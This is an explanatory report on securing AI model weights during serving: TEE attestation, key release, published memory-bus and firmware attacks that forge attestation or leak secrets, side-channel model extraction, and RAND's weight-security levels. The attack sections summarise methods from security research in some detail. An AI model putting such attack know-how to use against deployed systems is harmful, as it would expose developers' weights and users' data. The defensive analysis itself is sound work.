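All of these measures start after training. By then the weights have usually existed unencrypted on the training machines, and the owner should destroy those copies or protect them equally well. The guide covers only the period when the model is answering requests, and it notes that one insecure backup can undo the whole design. It also leaves out the connections between AI chips, a large omission for a frontier model, which is too big for one chip and has to send intermediate results between many.

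### The program behind an approved measurement

A measurement identifies a program precisely but does not show that the program is safe. Somebody has to examine the program before adding its measurement to the approved list, and the other parties need a reason to believe the examiner.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to read the protected program's source code. The file running on the server could still have been built from different source code. A customer who builds the program could add a function that saves the weights, and a model owner who builds it could add one that records the customer's data. Their strongest remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. One party builds and publishes the program, the others rebuild it, and everyone compares the results. OPAQUE's 5,948 matching files come from such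 a comparison, but it covered only the company's software kit, not the complete program that would serve a customer's model.

If a reproducible build is impossible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code. The parties can also adopt a program that a third party has built and vouched for, if they have good reason to trust that party.

The build machine is an attractive target because an attacker who controls it can insert malicious code before the program is measured. The builder will then approve the malicious program's measurement by mistake, and each later attestation will accurately report that the approved program is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that a build system for Intel's SGX downloaded some of its tools over an unencrypted connection, so someone with access to the network could have replaced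 them. The guide recommends starting from an empty system image and adding only what the program needs, since each extra library is more code to inspect.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* asks for less openness. It says that companies do not need unrestricted access to one another's source code if they agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and a policy for releasing keys. It reserves source review and reproducible builds mainly for high-assurance deployments, especially where the code handles customers' data. Companies with valuable serving software will probably prefer this approach. But a signature identifies only the program's supplier, so without an audit the customer must trust the supplier about what the program does.

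### NVIDIA's division of trust

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for companies that run large AI systems on their own machines. The design combines processors that have TEEs with NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. It uses open-source software called Confidential Containers, which runs each group of programs in Kubernetes inside its own small virtual machine. The encrypted model and the container files are unpacked only inside the TEE, so the host cannot read either. An agent inside the virtual machine requests the model key from a key broker and must pass attestation to get it. The virtual machine's operating system is kept small to reduce the code an attacker could exploit.

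Companies can adopt this without rewriting their AI programs, according to NVIDIA. The difficult part may be agreeing on responsibilities, which NVIDIA divides among seven parties:

| Party | What the others trust it to do | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved program and protect the model | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or logs |
| Company that owns the data | Decide which data may enter and what the service may log | Decrypted weights or model keys |
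| Platform operator | Launch the machines correctly and keep them available | Decrypted weights, model keys or the contents of protected memory |
| Confidential-computing software supplier | Provide correct measurements, patches and enforcement of key release | Model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Application developer | Control access and logging in the application | Decrypted weights or model keys |
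| Key-release authority | Enforce the release policy and keep an audit record | Administrative control of the machines, by default |
| End user | Supply permitted inputs | Model internals or administrative control |

When a hospital hosts the model itself, it may be both the data owner and the platform operator. This does not endanger the weights, because neither role should have the model key. If the hospital also becomes the key-release authority, its staff could change the conditions for release and unlock the weights themselves. The number of separate roles therefore matters less to the developer than whether one organization controls both the machines and the release of the key.

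NVIDIA expects the design to stop a host's administrator from reading protected memory, taking unencrypted weights from a disk or attaching debugging tools. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against vulnerable model-serving code, side channels, physical attacks or a dishonest administrator at the key service. The operator can also switch the machine off, so a developer who sells a service on a partner's equipment still depends on the partner to keep it running.

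Another excluded risk falls on the customer. The model provider could supply a malicious virtual machine image. The host could not see inside it, and the attestation would match the image the provider approved. The customer's network controls might catch data leaving, but reliably preventing the attack requires a way to check the image. More generally, Zhou and colleagues found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against that provider.

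These documents do not support the strongest language in the companies' announcements. NVIDIA's architecture article says the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure", although it excludes flaws in the application. Corvex's co-chief executive calls protection of the weights "a certainty". Showing that nobody can take the weights requires much more evidence than a valid attestation.

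### What the encryption costs in speed

Encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPU takes time, so how much a model slows down depends on how often data move between them. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes. The system has to encrypt and transfer all of it when loading the model, but can then leave the weights in the GPU's protected memory. A text reply of 4,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, adds only 16 kilobytes of traffic.

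With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full lists of log-probabilities for the same reply occupy about 800 megabytes, or 50,000 times as much as the text. Sending them all through an encrypted connection could therefore slow a provider down much more than sending only text. Encryption would also repeatedly slow systems that keep moving parts of a model between main memory and the GPU because the GPU is too small to hold the whole model.

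These figures estimate the amount of data, not the delay. A single percentage for the overhead would be misleading unless it came with the GPU, the model, the length of the prompts and replies, and the number of simultaneous requests. It should also separate loading from answering. Help Net Security's account of OPAQUE's H100 run describes the key exchange but gives no model, workload or speed, so it does not show how much performance a customer would lose. The Anthropic and Pattern Labs guide gives no timings either.

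### After the machine has the key

Under WCM, the protected program must renew its authorisation at fixed intervals after receiving a key. If it fails to do so, it must stop serving and erase the key. If the interval is one hour and the developer revokes a partner's permission a minute after a renewal, the partner could still run the model for another 59 minutes. A shorter interval would reduce that time, but it would also make a brief network failure more likely to stop an honest partner's service.

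Renewal works only if the program enforces the time limit. The program needs a clock that the host cannot slow down, or the hour might never end. It also has to actually erase the key from memory, and Siddique concedes that changing the program's status in Python does not show that it has. The program must also clear any decrypted weights from the GPU, because erasing the key does not remove them. Regular renewals need a service that is always available, which conflicts with the Anthropic guide's advice to keep the key service disconnected for the riskiest models, unless a separate service handles renewals.

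Revocation can stop an approved program from continuing and deny the key to machines that start later, but it cannot recall weights that someone has already copied in unencrypted form. A developer whose weights have leaked is in much the same position as one who published them. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that developers who release weights publicly cannot withdraw access later. According to a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper on open models, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), whoever holds the weights can change or remove the model's safety behaviour, and the provider can no longer enforce its safeguards on every copy. The release gate and its counter would not apply to a leaked copy either.

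A leak can happen without a break-in. Siddique gives the example of an approved program with a function that exports the weights. The hardware measures the program correctly and the broker finds it on the list, but the export function still works. The same applies to an alternate exit path for outputs, such as a forgotten diagnostic page that returns full log-probabilities. Somebody still has to check the approved program for such paths and monitor it after launch for flaws they missed.

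Old versions of the serving program are a risk for the same reason. Suppose version 1 has a flaw that lets an attacker run their own code inside the TEE, and version 2 fixes it. If the key service still accepts version 1, the partner's administrator can start it, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". It resembles rolling back a release counter, except that the administrator restores an old program instead of old records. Removing version 1's measurement from the list prevents the attack, but any partner that has not updated by then will lose service at its next restart or renewal.

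Removing the measurement is too late if the attacker has already extracted the model key, which still decrypts every stored copy of the weights encrypted with it. The developer can encrypt the remaining copies with a new key, but the attacker may have kept a copy encrypted with the old one. The theft of encrypted weights is therefore serious even if the thief cannot read them yet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may store the files until the key leaks or better computers can break the encryption. Corvex tries to reduce the second risk by delivering keys with ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. This should prevent someone who records the delivery today from using the recording to recover the model key later, but it does not protect the key if a faulty program in the TEE leaks it.

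## Attacks that forge hardware evidence or read through it

A developer who ships encrypted weights to a partner relies on the chip in the partner's server to sign only true statements. In October 2025, researchers announced that they had extracted an Intel signing key from a fully updated server with less than $1,000 of equipment. Anyone with such a key can forge evidence for an unprotected machine. In other attacks, the evidence stays genuine, but attackers infer a TEE's secrets from its behavior. So far, this kind of leakage threatens the weights of large language models far less than forged evidence does.

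### Keys read from the memory bus

Most of a server's memory sits in modules connected to the processor by a memory bus, and a TEE encrypts data before it crosses that bus. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone watching the bus can learn which addresses a protected program uses, but put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes recording the encrypted traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the motherboard. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

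Recording encrypted traffic would be useless if the encryption varied each time, but on current servers it does not. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the general form as

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, with m = T(a).

Here v is the value that the program stores, a is its address, P is the encryption function, and T turns the address into a mask m. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Nothing in the formula changes with time, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext c. If a program repeatedly writes "yes" or "no" to one address, an observer who learns which ciphertext means "yes" can read every later answer without breaking the encryption.

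Intel accepted this weakness to protect more memory. The older SGX design for PCs had stronger memory encryption but covered only 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. By matching ciphertexts in this way, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key of one of Intel's own enclaves from a single signing operation.

Two similar attacks appeared earlier in 2025 against servers with the older DDR4 memory. WireTap, from largely the same group, also recorded traffic passively, and SC Media reports that it extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM uses an interposer that changes the traffic. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the startup checks, and then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls, as its inventors explain in The Hacker News (2025). The device costs less than 50 euros, according to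 KU Leuven, where several of the inventors work.

| Attack | Hardware | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | Passive interposer made from second-hand electronics | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Switchable interposer, under €50 | Access to protected memory, including reading and writing on SGX |
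| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | Passive interposer, under $1,000 | Intel key that certifies a machine's attestations; signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

All three attacks require someone to open the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, because the researchers had to steer the secret data to the one memory channel they could observe. In a well-run data centre, the technician who can open the case and the administrator who controls the software may be different people, in which case a thief would need an accomplice. But a partner who owns the server has both kinds of access.

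### A valid signature from an unprotected machine

Intel certifies a key for each machine, and that key certifies the attestation keys that sign evidence. Chuang and colleagues extracted the machine's key, so they could create their own attestation keys and sign any report on any computer. If a forger used such a key against the broker that releases a model's decryption key, the broker's checks would go as follows:

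- The certificates lead back to Intel, because Intel certified the stolen key.
- The measurement is on the approved list, because the forger copied it from there.
- The nonce is fresh, because the forger put the broker's current challenge into the report.
- The transport key belongs to the forger, so the broker encrypts the model key for the forger to open.

The forger can then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer without running the release gate or its counter. The attack gets no harder as models grow, because a 32-byte key can unlock even a 140-gigabyte model.

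One extracted key is enough because a typical relying party checks that a machine is genuine but not which machine it is. An attacker can buy a suitable server, open it without time pressure and use its key elsewhere. TEE.fail extracted a key from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, so requiring the latest patches would not have excluded it.

The researchers also got past the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, without extracting a key from one, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. A GPU's report describes the GPU, but the relying party depends on the processor's TEE to confirm that this GPU is serving the approved program. Requiring GPU evidence therefore does not make up for forged processor evidence. Two applications built with dstack, a kit for running software in Intel's TDX, passed NVIDIA's check while running outside any TEE, and one of them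 was a front end for a language model.

The result for AMD was narrower. Zen 5 server chips hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read it. Chuang and colleagues used this access to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists AMD attestation keys among the attack's results, but the researchers claim such keys only for Intel in their own summary.

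Most of the systems they broke belonged to blockchain projects, which often let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation. Every validator in the Secret network holds the same master key in an enclave, so extracting secrets from one machine exposed the whole network's confidential data. A model served from 100 machines has the same weakness, because every machine needs the same weights and a thief can choose the least protected machine.

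### Forged AMD reports without opening the case

An administrator may not need an interposer to attack a server with an AMD Milan chip, the first generation with SEV-SNP. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin use only software to extract the secret from which Milan's attestation keys are derived.

AMD designed those keys so that old firmware could not pass for new. The chip starts with a root seed and hashes it repeatedly:

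seed₍ᵢ₋₁₎ = hash(seed₍ᵢ₎), starting from seed₍₂₅₅₎ = root seed.

Firmware with security version 10 receives a key based on seed 10. It can calculate seeds 9 and 8, but it cannot reverse the hash to find seed 11. An administrator who installs a flawed old version can therefore sign only as that version or an older one, and a relying party can refuse the report. (The real design repeats this for several layers of firmware.)

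The scheme fails if someone obtains the root seed, because every later key is derived from it. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They could then recover the seed because the hardware prevented software from reading the fuses that store it, but not from writing to them. With the seed, they could produce a valid report for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, for example through the server's remote management controller. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against an administrator with this access. The researchers have published working code, so repeating the attack takes much less skill than developing it.

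AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware released since 2021. That does not help a relying party much, because a dishonest administrator can install the older firmware, and AMD created versioned keys to reveal such downgrades. AMD also told the researchers that its expert saw no need to act on the seed extraction, since it depends on the earlier flaw, but the code that contains this flaw is permanently in the chip. A developer who distrusts the host's administrator would be wise to refuse Milan servers altogether.

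Intel has had a comparable problem. *SGAxe* extracted SGX attestation keys by exploiting a leak inside the processor, without any device on the bus, which let attackers pass off fake enclaves as genuine. Keeping visitors away from the machines would not have prevented either attack.

### Decision trees and small neural networks

Side-channel attacks can succeed even when the chip is genuine and runs exactly the approved program. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich et al., 2026) used them to copy decision trees, models that classify an input through a series of comparisons. A medical tree might first check whether a patient is over 50, and the result determines which comparison comes next.

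The attacker controls the host and can also send queries to the model. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the attacker runs the protected program one instruction at a time and reads the processor's performance counters to see which branch the program takes. On Intel's SGX, the attacker reconstructs the branches from traces left in the processor's branch predictor. By changing one input at a time, the attacker learns which feature each branch tests, then finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Finding a threshold between 0 and 100 to within 0.1 takes about log₂(1,000), or 10, queries.

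In tests on ten trees, the reconstruction method matched every prediction of the original. A tree with 17 nodes took 55 queries and one with 469 nodes took 20,632. For a tree with d features and l leaves, the number of queries grows roughly as

d·l + l·log₂(b/ε),

where b is the range of a feature and ε is the precision wanted. An earlier attack without side channels grows with l². It copied some trees well, but on a diabetes dataset its best copy agreed with the original only 54% of the time.

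The attack depends on how the developer compiled the software. On SGX, Sander and colleagues found a usable pattern in debug builds of OpenCV, a popular library, but not in any release build they tried. One release build was vulnerable on AMD. The SGX version can follow a path of at most eleven nodes, and only four of the ten test trees were that shallow. Within these limits, the result is strong evidence that a TEE does not hide a program's branches from its host.

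Watching which instructions run can reveal a decision tree, because the tree's branches are the model. It reveals little about a language model's weights, because a neural network performs nearly the same sequence of matrix multiplications whatever its weights are.

HyperTheft gets around this by watching encrypted memory. Yuan and colleagues recorded when successive writes to the same address produced identical ciphertexts, a pattern that depends partly on the weights. They trained a separate network to turn the record of one run into weights for a substitute model. The substitutes were 77–97% accurate on two-class tasks. With ten classes, a single simple substitute was 68–73% accurate, and a vote among 21 of them raised accuracy to 91–94%.

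These are working imitations, not copies of the original weights. For most of the models, Yuan and colleagues had to simulate the tool that collects the records, because it did not yet support AMD's current firmware. For the vision transformer, the closest relative of a language model in the experiments, they recovered only the self-attention layers. Their system also compresses each record into 64 numbers before it generates weights. That may be enough to describe how to tell two kinds of picture apart, but is far too little to capture 70 billion weights. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later attack, adds that a microcode patch can mitigate the ciphertext technique that HyperTheft uses. TEE.fail has since made ciphertexts visible again to anyone with an interposer.

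Park and colleagues timed individual instructions inside SGX and reconstructed the layers and settings of small networks with 93.6 to 97.3% accuracy, but did not obtain the weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights from memory-access patterns. Older query attacks needed around 100 queries per weight, or 7 trillion for a model with 70 billion weights. The 2025 attack improves on them, but even a large improvement might leave it impractical for a model of that size. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights by measuring power use is also harder than people think.

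### What language models leak

The best demonstration on language models recovers the customer's prompts rather than the developer's weights. Before a model processes a prompt, ordinary software looks up each piece of text in a table to find its token number. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) watched which parts of that table a program running inside Intel's TDX used, and reconstructed the prompt from them. The attack needs only control of the host's software, and it worked on three generations of Intel server chips. A protected GPU does not prevent it, because the lookup happens on the main processor.

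The researchers also built a defense, a table in which every lookup looks the same from outside. They made one for all 128,000 tokens of Meta's Llama 3.2 and report that the loss of speed is acceptable. Reading prompts does not give the host the weights or the log-probabilities, so a developer's limits on releasing them would still hold under this attack. The attack would do much more harm to users whose prompts are confidential, such as a hospital that sends patient records to someone else's server.

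Language models are more exposed when only part of the computation runs in a TEE. Some designs for phones and other personal devices run a small part of the model in the TEE and send the rest, disguised, to an ordinary GPU. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues found weaknesses in the disguise applied to the weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines a related shortcut, where the TEE hides data by adding noise prepared in advance. Developers who say a model runs "in a TEE" should therefore specify how much of the model runs there.

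No published attack described here has extracted the full weights of a large language model from a correctly configured TEE through side channels. This is moderately reassuring, since researchers have had good reason to try. But a future attack could combine leaked weights from one layer with knowledge of the rest, and thieves who had already succeeded would be unlikely to publish their methods.

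### Out of scope for the chipmakers

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the memory-bus attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips and to Xeon 6, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it did not plan to give the attacks an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because such attacks are out of scope.

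The chipmakers' technical documents supported this position before the attacks, but it doesn't fit how TEEs are commonly used. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it and whoever controls the data. A partner who can attach an interposer can undo that separation. Advice to rely on the operator's physical security therefore does little for a model owner who suspects the operator of theft.

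Newer hardware protects against only some of these attacks. Intel offers an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 chips that gives additional protection against redirected addresses, the method behind Battering RAM, but does not stop passive reading. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change existing chips' memory encryption through an update, and they expect bus attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

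AMD did issue fixes for another physical attack, even though it classed the attack as outside the threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes the attack, reported by Shen, which lets an attacker run unauthorised code on the security processor. The fixes cover several generations of server chips, including the newest EPYC 9005 series.

### Machines that stay trusted after a flaw is known

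A patch protects a relying party only once servers have installed it and the relying party refuses those that haven't. In *SoK: SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues studied how this worked for two products that depended on SGX, the Secret network and PowerDVD, a program that plays copy-protected discs. Neither vendor could meet its original security goals. Their summary at SGX.fail suggests that long update timelines and a complicated manual process were to blame.

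The delay has several stages. A chipmaker writes a fix and sends it to server manufacturers, they add it to their own firmware, and then each server's operator has to install it. In a May 2026 bulletin, AMD (2026) lists some fixes it had given manufacturers the previous November and tells customers to ask those manufacturers for the update.

Meanwhile the relying party must choose between cutting off honest partners and accepting vulnerable machines, just as it must with an outdated serving program. A company that sells a disc player to the public can't easily cut off paying customers whose computers are too old. A model developer with five partners is in a better position because it can agree with them on an update deadline before sending the weights.

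AMD's fix for Shen's physical attack did not change the bootloader's security version on Milan chips, so a relying party could not tell patched machines from unpatched ones by that number alone. It had to check a separate flag in the attestation report.

### Four ways to limit the damage

| Countermeasure | What it prevents | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded premises | Strangers opening servers and attaching devices | The thief works there or owns the building |
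| List of approved machines | Evidence signed with a key from any other machine | The thief has access to a machine on the list |
| Minimum firmware version | Use of versions with known flaws | No fix exists, or the attacker can forge the version |
| Revocation of a machine's certificate | Further use of a stolen key | Nobody knows about the theft |

A list of approved machines is probably the most valuable addition to ordinary attestation. An attacker who extracts a key from a server bought online cannot use it to gain access, because that server's certificate is not on the relying party's list. Intel says that platform owners can identify the certificates of the machines they control, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or checks on a machine's location. The check depends on the reliability of the person who confirms where the machine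 is.

Guarded premises and an approved list work well together when a third party, such as a large cloud company, owns the building, because the partner rents the machines but cannot open them. If the partner keeps the machines on its own premises, the list shows only that the key came from those premises. The developer would then need its own guards, seals or inspections, or an isolated facility that it controls.

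Revocation is the weakest of the four against a careful thief. A passive interposer leaves the machine's software up to date, so the machine's certificate still passes checks after the key is stolen. A key service might detect that one certificate is being used to request a model far more often than one server should, but a thief needs only one successful request to get the weights.

### Which attackers TEE evidence still excludes

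These attacks do not change the risk from a remote customer or an intruder inside the TEE, because TEE evidence never excluded either. An intruder who controls only software outside the TEE has at most the powers of the host's administrator.

Against that administrator, TEE evidence still has considerable value if the machine is current, properly patched and physically out of reach. In that case, the published software attacks give the administrator prompts, decision trees or details of small networks, but not the weights of a large language model. On Milan chips, the evidence no longer rules out intrusion by the administrator, because Shen and Qin's method can forge it. It also doesn't rule out intrusion by someone who has physical access and controls the software, at least on the Intel servers that TEE.fail covers. On AMD's newer chips, the same kind of attacker has read secrets from a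 TEE but has not been shown to forge its attestation by that route.

A TEE with such flaws is usually better than none if everything else stays the same. An administrator who could have copied unprotected weights in minutes now needs equipment, skill and access to the machine. But people who trust a TEE may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Suppose a developer without TEEs would give a model to two closely vetted partners, each with a 1% chance of letting someone steal it. With TEEs, the developer accepts 40 partners and the chance at each falls to 0.2%. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

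1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is about 2% for the two partners and 7.7% for the 40. These figures are invented, but they show how a TEE can make every site five times safer and still nearly quadruple the chance of losing the model. The developer would do better to vet partners as if the TEE might fail, and to treat the attestation as a reason to worry less about their remote administrators.

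## Security levels for model weights and isolated data centres

A developer who expects that a TEE might fail needs other protections, and how many depends on who might try to steal the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. Confidential computing first appears at the fourth level. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third level.

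### Five levels, defined by the attacker

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | No set number |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | No set number |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations | 4 |
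| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. The experts estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. Getting a spy hired, for instance, had at most a 20% chance of success for the three weakest kinds of attacker, 40–60% for the fourth and more than 80% for the fifth. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the method that the defence blocks.

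A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. The number of layers rises steeply because states may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

The experts agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company's level is therefore an expert judgement about its defences, and nobody has measured how often a Level 4 system stops an intelligence agency.

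### Confidential computing enters at Level 4

At Level 3, software can do much of the work. Employees may use the weights only through a program that makes copying them difficult, for example. At Level 4 RAND stops relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It adds confidential computing "when available", on three conditions:

- The TEE must protect against physical attacks.
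- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there.
- The TEE must run only signed code that somebody has audited, and the code may output nothing except the model's response.

Today's servers would have difficulty meeting the first condition, since Intel and AMD treat attacks on the memory bus as out of scope. The second condition, read literally, rules out a key broker that sends the key to an approved machine. The third would allow the release of log-probabilities, because the model produces them. RAND suggests adding a little noise to them at Level 4, but at Level 3 it accepts an interface that returns full logits, which are enough for Carlini and colleagues' attack.

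In addition to the TEE, RAND recommends storing the weights on dedicated machines, with a few managed connections as the only way in or out. Requests and replies pass through chips, such as FPGAs, that the operator configures for one simple task and that do not run arbitrary programs. The cables limit how fast data can leave. Guards keep phones and laptops away, and the company's own testers repeatedly try to smuggle the weights out, which could reveal an exit path that attestation would miss.

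Level 5 allows the weights to be kept either on a completely isolated network or inside a new kind of device, modelled on the hardware security modules that banks and certificate authorities use to protect cryptographic keys. The device would process requests and allow limited retraining, but its circuits would prevent it from outputting the weights. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device and judged Level 5 impossible to achieve at the time.

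### 262 controls or a purpose-built data centre

Two RAND reports from August 2026 turn parts of this scale into more detailed plans. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, covering 31 methods of attack. It adapts them from Special Publication 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and estimates that a company could phase them in within six to 12 months. Many companies already use that catalogue, so they would mostly be extending what they already do.

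RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a Level 5 data centre designed from scratch, starting with the building. The design protects trained models while they answer requests and does not cover training. It divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with one-way links, and uses formal methods on the most critical components.

A one-way link, or data diode, lets data physically travel in one direction only. An optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other would do this. What the link protects depends on which way it points:

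- A link that brings requests in cannot carry weights out.
- A link that carries monitoring logs to a separate network, as RAND recommends at Level 4, prevents an intruder from going back to edit them.
- A link that carries replies out could also carry weights, so something else has to inspect or limit the traffic.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas each of the 14 tests of Das's release gate checks one situation. A proof is much stronger evidence, but it does not cover a mistake in the specification, or a signal leaking from a wire if the specification doesn't mention such leaks.

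This level of security requires a data centre with little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such a facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation co-written by a RAND researcher, Comer and Young (2026) chose a data centre that operates intermittently, tolerates delays, has no networking and keeps very few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside".

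RAND now says that such a data centre is possible with proven technology. Its 2024 verdict was more pessimistic because it concerned defending internet-connected systems with off-the-shelf products, and the new design uses neither. RAND also urges its readers to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is about the component technologies and is not yet evidence that a finished data centre would keep out a determined state.

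A third document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers training and research, where staff need much more freedom with the weights. This first draft from an industry task force proposes a network with no outside connections. Machines on the network with direct access to the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", which are rooms or buildings full of hardware rather than small TEEs. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and any transfer above its bandwidth limit must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

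They also find that current AI chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the processor's TEE to isolate their memory. Current chips also don't stop someone from combining permitted operations to steal data. In a simple example from RAND, a thief repeatedly calls a function that returns one weight at a time until they have the whole model. The task force hopes to make Level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and tells companies to approach chipmakers now because such features take years to develop.

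### Who can undo each kind of control

| Kind of control | Examples from RAND's levels | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Two people approve changes to sensitive code (Level 3); nobody works on the system alone (Level 5) | Colluding, careless or coerced staff |
| Software | Restricted interfaces to the weights, alerts about unusual traffic (Level 3) | An intruder or administrator who controls the software |
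| Physical or hardware-enforced | Locked data centres (Level 3); TEEs, limited cables and one-way links for logs (Level 4); isolated networks (Level 5) | Someone inside the building, or whoever made or installed the equipment |

Most of the Level 3 measures in RAND's 2024 list are procedures and software, backed by physical security such as locks and guards. A company can reach Level 3 without any TEE. Its rating would then be no evidence that administrators can't read decrypted weights, though it would suggest that few people have the chance to and that those people are monitored.

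The procedures are still necessary with hardware in place. Someone has to inspect the one-way link and check that nobody has installed a second cable next to it. The task force doubts that private companies can vet their staff well enough for Level 5 without government help.

### Nine days for a terabyte

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold its weights. The limits were among more than 100 new controls for AI Safety Level 3, a level on Anthropic's own scale, which is separate from RAND's. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that such limits make a model's size an advantage for the defender. A terabyte of weights is more than 60 million times larger than a text reply of 4,000 tokens.

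The time needed to move a file is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second.

Copying one terabyte at 10 megabits a second takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. The delay is useful only if somebody notices the theft in time. If the security team stops the thief after one day, the thief already has 108 gigabytes.

A thief may not need the whole weight file. RAND notes that a model often still performs well when each weight is cut to four bits, so a thief could leave behind most of the data in a larger file. Part of a model may also be dangerous without the rest. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size.

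| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 5% of a 1-terabyte model a year (RAND's example for Level 4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example for one Level 3 interface) | 285 years | 29 years |

The limit in the last row applies to a single interface, while the Level 4 limit covers all connections combined, so the last row is less strict than it looks. Quotas add up across users, as they do across accounts that collect logit vectors. RAND suggests giving approved researchers 1 gigabyte of output a month each, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but all 50 together would need 20 months, or two months for 100 gigabytes. Their combined 600 gigabytes a year is far above the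 total of 1% of the weights a year that RAND gives as an example in the same passage.

RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes of data a month to leave an isolated Level 5 network, which is 12 times the Level 4 limit for a one-terabyte model. However, at Level 5 several people must approve each removal, and each disc or drive may hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

### What a tight limit does to the service

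RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are useful or ruin legitimate work. That depends heavily on the service. A limit of 50 gigabytes a year allows about 8,600 replies a day of 4,000 tokens each, which might be enough for a government office, but a public chatbot would use it up almost at once.

Compression could fit more text within the output limit, because text compresses much more easily than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests going further by having the most capable model send out only short answers to a weaker model's questions. The weaker model, under a looser limit, would then write the full reply for the user.

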